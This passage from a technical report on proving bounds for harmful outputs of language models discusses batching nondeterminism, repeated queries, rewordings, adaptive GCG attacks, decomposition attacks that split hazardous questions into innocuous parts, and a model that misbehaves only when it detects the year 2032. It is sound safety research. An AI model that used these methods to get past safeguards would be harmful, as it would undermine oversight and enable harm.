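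Nazeri and colleagues also give an example with ordinary sampling, in which one prompt produced no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1. This is weak evidence that harmful responses are more likely at the higher temperature. If the two samples were the same size and had the same harm probability, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four harmful responses came from the sample at temperature 1.

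### Greedy decoding gives a yes or no

With greedy decoding and exactly reproducible arithmetic, each prompt has only one response, so its probability of harm is either 0 or 1. A single run is enough to determine which, and the result needs no confidence level. A tester who wants to cover all users' prompts still has to bound the share of prompts whose greedy response is harmful.

Scholten and colleagues propose training a model to have more concentrated next-token probabilities on questions whose answers it should forget, while keeping its other answers varied. They combine this with training that removes the unwanted answers, because otherwise the model might become more certain of them.

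In practice, greedy decoding can still give different responses to the same prompt, as in Larsen's tests. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes several requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The same batch always gives the same result, but users can't control the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is.

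*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these small differences can change which token ranks first when the top two have nearly equal scores. Every later token then depends on the new choice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B received one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight copies, the response differed from the 58th token onward, while the other three batches reproduced the original. Setting a random seed doesn't prevent this because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, a seed controls only the randomness of sampling.

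*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often batching changes refusals. Automated scoring of three small models suggested that 0.51% of safety verdicts changed. One person then reviewed 63 candidate cases and judged only 17 to be real changes, which lowered the estimated rate to 0.16%. In a wider, automatically scored test of 15 models, the rates ranged from 0 to 2.39%.

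The changes had no consistent direction across the tests. In the wider test, 159 were from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In a separate test that varied which requests shared a batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards the unsafe answer. Although the changes are rare, they matter for a proof. A tester who runs a greedy model a million times in the same batch setting may only get the same answer a million times, which gives no bound for a busier server.

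Rounding also affects sampled responses. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that its effect is negligible on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant on those between 0.2 and 0.8. This fits the softmax formula, since changing the gap between two scores by g at temperature T changes a two-way probability q by about q(1 − q)g/T, which is largest when q is one half.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports measurements that give a rough idea of g. On a set of maths problems, the probability of the top token typically had a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.006 when the models used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. For a token with probability 0.5 at temperature 1, a change of 0.004 corresponds to a g of 0.016, which would change the probability of a one-in-a-million opening by only 1.6%.

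Over a whole response, the worst-case factor is exp(L × g/T). With 100 tokens and g = 0.016, this is about 5 at temperature 1 and about 9 million at temperature 0.1. These figures are not proven limits because they use a typical value of g, but they show why rounding matters more as the temperature approaches zero.

Operators can remove the effect of batch size with software that always adds numbers in the same order. When Kadadekar re-ran 55 cases that earlier tests had flagged, 22 verdicts changed with standard software and none changed with the batch-independent version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

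Other ways of speeding up a server need their own checks. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) found no detectable change in safety under greedy decoding, in a core test of 16,783 samples and an expansion of 44,066. Most of its comparisons passed a test of whether the difference was at most three percentage points, which is far too coarse for a one-in-a-million claim. The paper leaves temperatures above zero for later work.

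### When users choose the settings

The simplest solution is for the operator to fix every setting on the server, including the truncation rule, the number format and the batching software. The tester then samples from exactly that system.

If users can choose from a short list of settings, the tester can prove a separate bound for each one. Suppose there are 20 combinations of temperature and truncation, and the tester divides a 5% error rate equally among them. Proving a bound of one in a million then requires about 6 million harmless responses per combination, or 120 million for each prompt, compared with 3 million for a single combination. If harmful text stays harmful whatever follows it, the tester needs to test only the longest length limit.

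Allowing any temperature from 0.5 to 2 requires far more testing. With 100 tokens and a score range of 30, the conversion formula loosens the bound by a factor of 2 unless a tested temperature is very close to the user's choice. The tester would need bounds at about 3,250 temperatures and a total of 72 billion harmless responses per prompt. An operator can avoid this by rounding the user's choice to the nearest value on a short list of temperatures.

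Some defences give a guarantee that doesn't depend on temperature. If a filter blocks a prompt before the language model receives it, the model's temperature makes no difference. The cap that Emde and colleagues enforce with a reference model also holds at every temperature, as long as their filter computes the large model's probabilities with the settings the user chose.

Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, which could do something similar for single prompts. The system starts a greedy response and checks whether its opening matches a list of known refusals. If it keeps matching, the system returns the greedy refusal. Otherwise, the system discards that text and samples a new response at the chosen temperature. At temperature 2, this raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. Depending on the model, the check missed between 2.5% and 20% of greedy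 refusals, mostly because their opening wording wasn't on the list.

Howard and colleagues describe their results as empirical, without a formal guarantee. But if the system returns the greedy refusal for a particular prompt and the judge labels it harmless, the harm probability for that prompt is zero at every temperature. This guarantee requires batch-independent software, since a change in rounding could otherwise make the system sample a response instead. It also requires the operator to control the server, because someone who downloads an open model can skip the check and choose any temperature.

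## What happens to a bound under repeated queries

Most of the bounds so far limit the chance that a single response is harmful. But a user who gets a refusal can send the same prompt again, and a popular service answers millions of prompts a day, so even a very small risk per response can add up.

### From one response to many

If a user sends a prompt with harm probability p in n separate conversations, all n responses are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful response is therefore

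1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of at least one harmful output is 63% for a million independent queries at one in a million each. For n queries with probability p each, this chance never exceeds n × p, a limit known as the union bound. The union bound doesn't require independent draws, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, however the events are related.

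Real users also reword their prompts, and in a chat the model reads the earlier turns too. Suppose p is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful response for every prompt a user might send and every conversation that might precede it. Then each response is harmless with probability at least 1 − p, whatever came before it. Multiplying over n responses again gives a probability of at least (1 − p)ⁿ that all are harmless, so both limits hold even if the user chooses each prompt after reading the previous answer. If p covers only one wording, or only the first turn of a conversation, neither limit applies to such a user.

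To keep the total risk over a million queries below 1%, p has to be about 10⁻⁸ or less. By the single-prompt sample rule, proving this at 95% confidence takes 298 million harmless responses (own arithmetic, like the other worked figures in this section). In general, if a tester draws N responses to a prompt and all are harmless, the total risk over n later queries is at most

1 − α^(n/N)

where α is the accepted error rate, here 5%. A test with as many responses as the later use (N = n) gives a bound of 95%, which is nearly useless. Ten times as many give 26%, and it takes 298 times as many to reach 1%. So for each response that users will ever get to this prompt, the tester needs to sample about 300.

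The 5% error rate doesn't grow with n, because every query relies on the same test. But if that test gave a false bound, the bound is false for all the queries.

An operator could get a weaker guarantee by deploying the system only if all N test responses are harmless. The chance that the system passes and later gives a harmful response is (1 − p)^N × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). With N = 37n, this is below 1% for every value of p, because a risky system usually fails the test and a safe one rarely causes harm afterwards. A million queries would then require 37 million test responses. The 1% bound limits how often the whole procedure ends in harm, but it doesn't prove a 1% limit for the particular system that passed.

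### Why average rates mislead

Very different sets of prompts can have the same average, such as a published refusal rate, and retries affect those sets differently. Each row of this table has a mean harm probability of 0.001. The figures are the chance of at least one harmful response when a user picks a prompt at random and sends it repeatedly.

| How the risk is spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
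|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 0.1% of the time | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |
| One prompt in 10 fails 1% of the time, the rest never | 0.1% | 0.96% | 10% |
| One prompt in 1,000 always fails, the rest never | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the user instead picks a new random prompt for each of the 1,000 attempts, the chance is 63% in all three cases.

For a randomly picked prompt, using the mean in the formula can only overestimate the effect of retries, because 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ rises more slowly as p increases. But the mean doesn't limit the risk from someone who chooses the prompt. In the last row, anyone who learns the failing prompt can get a harmful response every time.

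### What repeated sampling finds

The repeated-sampling test by Angell and colleagues on 313 harmful requests gave these results for all five models:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

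These counts are strong evidence against a one-in-a-million bound for many of the requests. If a request had at most a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer per sample, 10,000 samples would include one at most 1% of the time. If all 313 requests met that bound, we would expect at most about three to produce a harmful answer. Instead, 56 did for Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five models, and about 230 did for Llama 3.1 8B.

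This conclusion depends on the judge, because false alarms accumulate as harmful answers do. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The Olmo result suggests that this judge has a lower false-alarm rate. If the rate were the same for every request, a rate above about 2 in 100,000 would flag more than the 17.9% of requests flagged for Olmo. The rate might still be higher for other models, whose refusals are worded differently.

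Which of two models looks safer can depend on how many responses are sampled. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten et al., 2025) tested four small models on 100 harmful requests, using prompts from GCG and other known attacks. With one response per GCG prompt, the attack succeeded on 20% of the requests for Gemma 3 1B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses per prompt, the rates were 87% and 79%. Over the same increase in responses, the success rate rose from 4% to 52% for a version of Llama 2 7B with extra training to return to refusing after a bad start, but only from 2% to 11% for Llama 3 8B with a defence called Circuit Breakers.

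Beyer and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B, without any attack, gave at least one harmful response to 46% of requests within 50 samples and to 65% within 1,000. Their judge had a lower threshold for harm than Angell and colleagues' judge, and the requests were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. If every request had the same harm probability, a rate of 46% after 50 samples would imply nearly 100% after 1,000. The much slower rise means that the requests differ widely in risk.

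Unlearning tests have the same pattern. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure how well the most revealing of k sampled answers matches information that a model's developers tried to remove. For a yes-or-no judge, this is the chance that at least one of the k answers reveals it. If c of N sampled answers do so, they estimate the chance as

1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one revealing answer. It is right on average, but it is not an upper bound. If none of 200 samples leaks, the estimate is zero for every k up to 200, while the 95% upper bound on the chance of at least one leak in 128 answers is 85%.

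On questions about fictional authors, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model treated with NPO, a common unlearning method, scored 0.206 with one answer and 0.745 with 128. Adding the training method that Scholten and colleagues proposed, which makes outputs less varied, didn't help. That version scored 0.246 with one answer and 0.764 with 128.

Many of these apparent leaks may be lucky guesses or errors by the judge. A model that had never been trained on the information scored 0.169 with one answer and 0.622 with 128. Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a method that repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and trains it against the answers that leak. The resulting model's score rose only from 0.001 to 0.041, far below that of the model never trained on the information, so the method appears to steer the model away from correct answers it might otherwise guess.

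### Forecasting further attempts

The slow rise in average success often follows a simple curve. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed data from a jailbreaking experiment that Hughes and colleagues published in 2024. The experiment covered 159 harmful prompts, and the models included versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. If S is the average success rate after n attempts per prompt, the data for most models fit

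−ln(S) ≈ a × n^(−b)

for constants a and b that depend on the model. When S is close to 1, the left side is roughly the share of prompts that haven't yet produced harm. This curve is a power law, and it falls much more slowly than the formula for a single prompt, under which −ln(S) shrinks roughly as (1 − p)ⁿ.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in risk between prompts. The prompts with high harm probabilities produce harmful output early, so those that remain have ever lower probabilities. The researchers prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of prompts with harm probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. The converse also holds under mild conditions. A smaller b means that more prompts have extremely low harm probabilities, so further attempts add less. With b = 0.3, for example, halving the share of prompts that have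 not yet produced harmful output takes about ten times as many attempts.

Llama 3 8B was an exception because its success rate rose faster than any power law. Every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, so no very hard prompts slowed the average down.

A fitted power law is useful for forecasting but can't replace a bound. It depends on how many prompts have harm probabilities near zero, and samples give almost no information about those probabilities. If a prompt has a harm probability of 10⁻⁵, 10,000 sampled responses will all be harmless about 90% of the time, making it look the same as a prompt at 10⁻¹². Schaeffer and colleagues assume the distribution belongs to a family of smooth curves and fit it to the share of prompts with no successes. On synthetic data, this method estimated b with about a tenth of the error of an ordinary curve fit, but it doesn't bound the harm probability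 of a particular prompt.

### What happens to each kind of bound

A harm probability of exactly zero stays zero however often the user repeats a request. Erase-and-check achieves this for requests that its deterministic filter flags, but a request that the filter misses gets through every time.

The SmoothLLM vote has a small chance of failing on each attempt. With ten copies that are each safe with probability 0.8, the vote is safe 99.36% of the time, but over 100 fresh attempts the chance of at least one failure is 47%. The chance of a wrong majority falls roughly exponentially with the number of copies. With 50 copies, the chance of at least one failure in a million attempts is 39%, and with 68 copies it is below 1%. These results assume that each copy is safe with probability 0.8 for every attack prompt the user sends.

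An operator can make exact retries useless by deriving the smoothing noise and the sampling seed from the prompt with a secret key. The same prompt then always gets the same response, provided the software is reproducible. But changing one word produces new noise and a new chance of failure, so a user who tries 100 such edits may again have a 47% chance of at least one success. Fixed noise also makes failures permanent. In the ten-copy example, about one attack prompt in 157 would work every time, for anyone who copied it.

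Certified detectors also need little extra computation to handle repeated attempts. In the earlier example, a filter that checks 300,000 noisy copies lets a covered attack through with probability at most one in a million. Checking about 400,000 copies lowers that bound to 10⁻⁸, which keeps the total risk over a million attempts to at most 1%. But the guarantee covers only edits within the small certified neighbourhood of a request that the tester has checked.

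The bound from a reference model G covers all prompts, so it holds for users who adapt. Over n queries, the limit of c × G(H) on each response becomes

n × c × G(H)

With c = 1,024, keeping the total risk over a million queries below 1% requires G(H), the chance that G writes something harmful, to be below about 10⁻¹¹. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 305 billion harmless samples from G. That is roughly 1,000 times as many as a bound for a single prompt requires, but the resulting bound covers every prompt.

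### Harm spread over several answers

The formulas so far count only responses that are harmful on their own. A user can also ask several innocent-looking questions and combine the answers into something harmful. A judge that evaluates each response separately may correctly label every answer harmless by its own definition, but n × p then leaves out the harm from combining them.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small attacking model broke each question into innocuous parts, put them to a larger model behind a safety filter, and used the answers to choose an option. The researchers measured what the attacking model gained by comparing its confidence in the correct option before (a) and after (b):

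leakage = b × log(b/a)

The factor b gives more weight to gains that leave the attacker confident. An increase from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 100 times as much as one from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold.

On the biology questions, splitting gave an average leakage of 0.95 with one attacking model and 0.59 with the other. An adapted version of PAIR, which tries to get a direct answer, gave 0.43 and 0.28. Splitting also gave higher leakage on chemistry, but for one of the two models the difference could easily be chance. Better exam answers are only a rough proxy for the ability to cause harm, but the test shows that a filter on individual messages can miss useful information spread across several.

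Glukhov and colleagues also prove a bound on the total leakage. If a safeguard limits the expected leakage from any single answer to ε, then n answers leak at most

n × ε + a term for dependence between the answers

This resembles the union bound, but it covers only questions that the attacker fixes in advance. The extra term is zero under certain independence conditions, such as when the answers are independent given what the attacker wants to know.

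The safeguards make the model much less useful. One that Glukhov and colleagues describe returns the model's answer with some probability t and a blank otherwise. Suppose a single answer could reveal the whole secret, and the attacker can ask six questions. To keep the chance of revealing it below one in a million, t has to be at most one in six million. A safeguard that can tell dangerous questions from harmless ones could withhold answers only to the dangerous ones, but the attack works because each of its questions looks harmless. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general trade-off, which limits what honest users can learn when their questions overlap with the forbidden subject.

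Reference-model caps have a similar weakness. If each response can be at most c times as likely as it is under the reference model, a particular series of n responses can be up to cⁿ times as likely. With c = 1,024, each response can carry ten bits of information that the reference model doesn't have, so 1,000 responses can carry 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters at eight bits each.

Cohen proves an extreme version of this for near access-free models. However small the permitted departure k from the safe model, a model can satisfy the definition and still let a user reconstruct its entire training data with probability above 99%. In the proof, the safe model outputs only random bits. If k is 0.01, the real model may output a given bit of the protected text correctly with probability 0.5035 instead of 0.5. A user who requests that bit about 112,000 times and takes the majority answer will be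 right 99% of the time. The number of queries needed to reconstruct the whole dataset grows only polynomially with the dataset's length and with 1/k.

No single response in that example contains a recognisable part of the text, so a judge that reads responses one at a time would find nothing. Cohen built the model to prove a point about the definition, and notes that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in practice.

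Cohen's alternative is to bound the result of the user's whole interaction. Suppose that a user would produce a copy with probability at most β after any number of queries to a model trained without the protected work. If the developer trains the real model with differential privacy, the probability of copying is at most roughly

e^ε × β × N

Here ε is the privacy parameter and N is the number of protected works that the training data draws on. The number of queries doesn't appear separately because differential privacy limits how much any one item can influence the trained model, and more queries can't increase that influence. They may still increase β. The theorem also requires that no protected work appears in more than one training item, even as a parody or adaptation. This makes the theorem, like the split-data method for copyright, hard to apply to dangerous knowledge.

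### Do rate limits help?

An operator who can't lower the probability of harm per response can still limit n, the number of queries. If every response has a harm probability of at most one in a million, a user limited to 100 queries a day has at most a 3.6% chance of getting a harmful response in a year. If that user has 100 accounts, the bound rises to 97%. A per-user cap also doesn't change the total risk across a service with millions of users, and it doesn't apply to someone who runs an open model at home.

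For weaker systems, a cap has to be very strict to make much difference. In the test of Llama 3.1 8B without an attack, cutting the number of samples from 1,000 to 50 lowered the share of requests with a harmful answer only from 65% to 46%. Most of the requests that produced a harmful answer did so within the first 50 samples, so the cap mainly helps with requests that rarely produce one.

Limiting refusals could work better than limiting all queries. If the operator suspends an account after ten refusals, the ten-copy SmoothLLM vote has a 6% chance of failing before the suspension, compared with 47% over 100 attempts. The rule would hardly affect ordinary users, who rarely get refusals.

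Neither kind of limit does much to prevent harm assembled from individually harmless answers. Glukhov and colleagues capped the number of interactions, and attacks typically used only six. With the less conspicuous of the two attacking models, the filter raised an average of 0.03 flags per attack on the biology questions. At that rate, an account could complete about 330 attacks before an operator with a ten-flag limit suspended it.

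## Attackers who choose prompts after seeing the defence

An adaptive attacker chooses prompts with knowledge of the defence or of its earlier responses, and can do so even when the number of queries is limited. Whether a bound holds against such an attacker depends on which side has to choose first.

A filter that blocks a fixed list of prompts can stop any single harmful prompt if the defender writes the list after seeing that prompt. But no list of practical length contains every harmful prompt, so an attacker who sees the list first can always write a harmful prompt that isn't on it.

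An upper bound for one prompt has the same weakness. It limits p(x) only for the x that the tester chose, while an adaptive attacker wants the largest p(x) over all prompts, which the bound doesn't limit. Lower bounds do carry over, because the worst prompt's harm probability is at least as high as that of any tested prompt. If the tree search of Nazeri and colleagues proves that one prompt has a harm probability of at least 10⁻⁷, the same is true of the worst prompt.

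This is also why a smoothed system has to draw its noise after it receives the prompt. An attacker who could predict the noise could look for a prompt that succeeds against that draw, and the certificate would not apply.

### Ordinary rewordings

Finding a worse prompt can take little skill. One request in the rewording test by Angell and colleagues was about demeaning someone because of their gender. For Phi-4, the estimated harm probability was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 300 million times as high, with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

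A user who kept repeating the original prompt would need about 139 billion attempts for a 50% chance of a harmful answer (this report's calculation, like the other worked figures in this section). With the worst rewording, the user would need about 460. Someone who didn't know which of the 25 rewordings was worst could try each one 460 times, for a total of about 11,500 attempts.

The low estimate is less trustworthy than the high one. Importance sampling can miss most of the harm when harm is very rare, and a value of 5 × 10⁻¹² is too small to check by ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues used ordinary sampling to check rewordings with the highest estimates, and the results roughly agreed. The factor of 300 million may therefore be exaggerated, but the worst rewordings are probably dangerous.

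A wording that makes harmful output more likely on one model can also do so on another. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the same rewording was the worst of the 25 for both Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 7B. It raised the estimated probability of harmful output from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19 for Phi-4 and from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45 for Qwen. An attacker may be able to find such a wording on a model they can download and then use it on one they can't.

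### Guarantees over a distribution of prompts

A tester can allow for rewording by testing a distribution of prompts, D, instead of a single prompt. The average harm probability is

p̄ = Σ D(x) p(x)

If the tester draws a new prompt from D for every response, each response is harmful with probability p̄. So if three million responses are all harmless, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that p̄ is at most one in a million, the same bound as when testing a single prompt.

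Conformal methods give a related guarantee about the next prompt. They assume exchangeability, meaning that the tested prompts and the next one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Suppose a developer has 999 known attacks and a filter that gives each prompt a suspicion score. The developer sets the blocking threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If the next attack is exchangeable with the known ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest ten places, so the filter misses it at most 1% of the time.

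This proof needs no assumption about how the filter or the language model works. But if an attacker learns the threshold and writes prompts that score below it, the new prompts aren't exchangeable with the old ones, and the filter may miss all of them.

Even without an attacker, the ranking argument is of little use for bounding the worst case in a large deployment. If m tested prompts and n new ones are exchangeable, the prompt with the highest harm probability is a new one with probability n/(m + n). With 1,000 tested prompts and 100,000 new ones, that is 99%, and exchangeability doesn't limit how far the new prompt's harm probability can exceed the highest in the test.

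Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict this by extrapolation. They estimate the harm probability of each test prompt and look at the highest values. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations, suggests that for many distributions

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

for constants C and k. Jones and colleagues fit the constants to the ten highest values in the test and extend the curve. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have harm probabilities above 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have values above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten, the worst of 100,000 prompts should have a harm probability of about 1.7%, although the tester has seen nothing close to that.

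Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly using the probability of one particular harmful answer as a stand-in for harm. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but it was too low 34% of the time, so it can't serve as an upper bound. The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model.

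Angell and colleagues make similar forecasts using estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They split their 7,725 reworded prompts at random and used 30% to accurately predict the worst harm probability among the other 70%. But a random split puts rewordings of almost every request in both parts, so the test shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the effect of new requests.

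### Estimating failures that nobody has found

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied average risk at temperature zero, which is the share of prompts that produce an unwanted output, in this case a particular next token. They used very small models, with one to four layers, and random prompts whose tokens were independent.

For each model and prompt distribution, the study ran about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true probabilities of output tokens, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. One group of methods searched for prompts that produced the token and corrected for the search with importance weights. The other group fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or scores and extrapolated to the rare event. The search methods gave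 better estimates on average.

Extrapolation is still interesting because searching for an input that produces a given output can be hopeless even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of how often the chosen value occurs.

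*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that search often estimates the probability of the rarest tokens as zero, while the best earlier extrapolation method tends to overestimate it. The paper proposes an algorithm that works in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, generates similar ones, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. A probability of 10⁻⁹ could then be the product of nine stage probabilities of one in ten. The staged method was less biased than the earlier method, but it relies on a fitted model of the activations, so its estimate has no guarantee.

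A tester can also treat the attackers as a distribution. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests doing this for a red team, a group that a developer asks to attack its model. A team that found nothing may still have had a small chance of success, and that chance is more informative about the risk than the team's failure. The essay also warns that users may search with more resources than the red team had.

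### How far a bound survives a change of prompts

Suppose the tester has bounded the average harm p̄ under D, and real prompts follow another distribution, A. If no prompt is more than c times as likely under A as under D, then

Σ A(x) p(x) ≤ c × Σ D(x) p(x) = c × p̄

Suppose prompts in Portuguese rise from 2% to 20% of traffic, and the relative frequencies within each language stay the same. Then c is 10, and an average harm of one in ten million can rise to at most one in a million, which it reaches if all the harm comes from Portuguese prompts. The reference-model bound uses the same step for responses.

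Random search, in which an attacker draws k prompts from D and sends the one that looks most promising, also has a c. The attacker can send a given prompt x only if it is among the k draws, which has probability at most k × D(x), so c is at most k however well the attacker chooses. This is why testing a distribution of rewordings would have helped with Phi-4. The worst of the 25 had an estimated harm probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³, so their average was at least 6 × 10⁻⁵, about 12 million times the estimate for the original wording.

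Deliberate search is different because the attacker doesn't have to pick from prompts that D produced. An attack such as GCG can end with a string that ordinary users would almost never type. If the attack always ends with the same prompt x*, then A(x*) is 1 and c must be at least 1/D(x*). If D never produces x*, no finite c is large enough.

One response, which Wu and Hilton suggest for detecting models that behave well only during tests, is to make D broad enough to include every possible prompt. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, so under any D some of them have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less. To guarantee a harm probability below one in a million for those strings, the tester would have to show that p̄ is below 10⁻¹⁰⁶. Most of those strings may be harmless, but the tester can't use the inequality to identify which ones.

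In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a catastrophic output requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the average probability of the output across inputs is 10⁻⁴⁰. An attacker who works out how to activate all 20 can get the output every time, even though that estimate is correct.

Extreme changes can happen without an attacker. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If no test prompt appears to come from 2032, the average harm in the test gives no bound on harm in that year.

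If only a share δ of the new traffic violates the limit c, the average probability of harmful output is still at most c × p̄ + δ, because each prompt in that share produces harmful output with probability at most 1. This bound is weaker. If new kinds of attack make up 1% of traffic, for example, it is above 1% however small p̄ is.

### A theorem about prompts that always exist

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain premises a prompt exists that makes a model misbehave, however rarely it misbehaves without one. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ with weight α and a well-behaved part P₊ with weight 1 − α. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s the odds of the bad part against the good one are

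α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A prompt that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ therefore shifts the model towards bad behaviour. The proof builds such a prompt from sentences drawn from P₋. It assumes each new sentence adds, on average, more than β to the log odds.

They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad part's expected score is at most some negative number γ after any prompt. For every ε above zero, the theorem then gives a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

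(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/β

With α at one in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.01, this is about 5.3, so six sentences are enough. Making the bad part another billion times rarer adds only about four sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of α. If harmful responses score −1 and harmless ones +1, an expected score of −0.9 means 95% of responses are harmful.

Common safeguards mean the attacker needs a longer prompt, but they don't make the attack impossible. A fixed safety instruction at the start increases the required length in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text it reads and make good behaviour more likely again, so the attacker has to write more. Sampling n responses and returning the best adds ln(n)/β sentences to the required length, which is less than three for a million responses when β = 5.

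Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. They trained a second copy to express disagreeable attitudes, used it in place of P₋, and gave the original model text sampled from it. The fitted values predicted a change after about three sentences, close to what happened. The default safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. This supports the mechanism for general attitudes but is weaker evidence for detailed dangerous instructions. Also, the separately trained copy isn't part of the original model.

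The paper's abstract describes the result as applying to any behaviour with a positive probability, but the theorem also requires the model to have a bad part that stays bad after every prompt and that a prompt could make more likely. A model that ignores its prompt and gives a harmful response one time in a million has no such part, because no prompt can raise the probability of harm. Real chat models do respond to their prompts, so the premises are much more plausible for them, though nobody has proved that the premises hold for every kind of harm.

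A system with a reference-model cap can also fall outside the theorem, for a similar reason. The theorem may well apply to the large model that drafts the responses, in which case some prompt makes a harmful draft almost certain. But the VALID filter of Emde and colleagues rejects drafts that the prompt has made much more likely than they are under the reference model, so the whole system's probability of harmful output is at most c × G(H). If that bound is small, the whole system can't meet the theorem's premises.

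### What adaptive attacks have found

The theorem implies that bad prompts exist, but an attacker still has to find them. Chen and colleagues built a stronger version of GCG that searches for prompts that defeat the complete system, including the defence, and ran it on 50 harmful requests with three models. They counted a defence as robust on a request if the response still contained a refusal phrase.

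Four of the defences were deterministic: a perplexity filter and three methods that add safety text to the prompt. They withstood the attack on 0% of requests in 11 of the 12 combinations of defence and model, and on 2% in the other. If a defence fails on all 50 requests tested, the share of similar requests on which it would hold is below 5.8% at 95% confidence. A judge that looks for refusal phrases counts some harmless answers as successful attacks, so the attacks probably caused less harm than these figures suggest, but the defences clearly did little against this attacker.

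Much of the attack's strength came from taking the defence into account. In a shorter run against Llama 3 8B with the perplexity filter, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. When the search ignored the filter and attacked only the model, success fell to 8%. A developer who ran only the weaker test could have concluded that the filter stops more than nine attacks in ten.

The randomised defences did much better in the same test. With token masking, 80% to 88% of responses remained refusals, compared with 82% to 86% for token replacement and 62% to 68% for SmoothLLM. Chen and colleagues don't take this as proof of safety, because noise can hinder the search without removing the prompts that the attacker is looking for. Suppose a small edit to a prompt raises an attack's success rate from 1% to 2%. With new noise in every run, an attacker would need about 1,200 runs of each version before the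 difference was twice its standard error, but an attacker who can do that many runs can still make progress.

Another reason they would expect true robustness to be low is that the attack could add 20 tokens, enough to change how a safety detector reads a request. With Llama 3 8B as the detector, their certificates for text appended to a request covered an average of about six substituted tokens. Neither those certificates nor the failed attacks show whether the detector is safe against every 20-token suffix.

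In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report breaking 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

### Inside and outside the certified set

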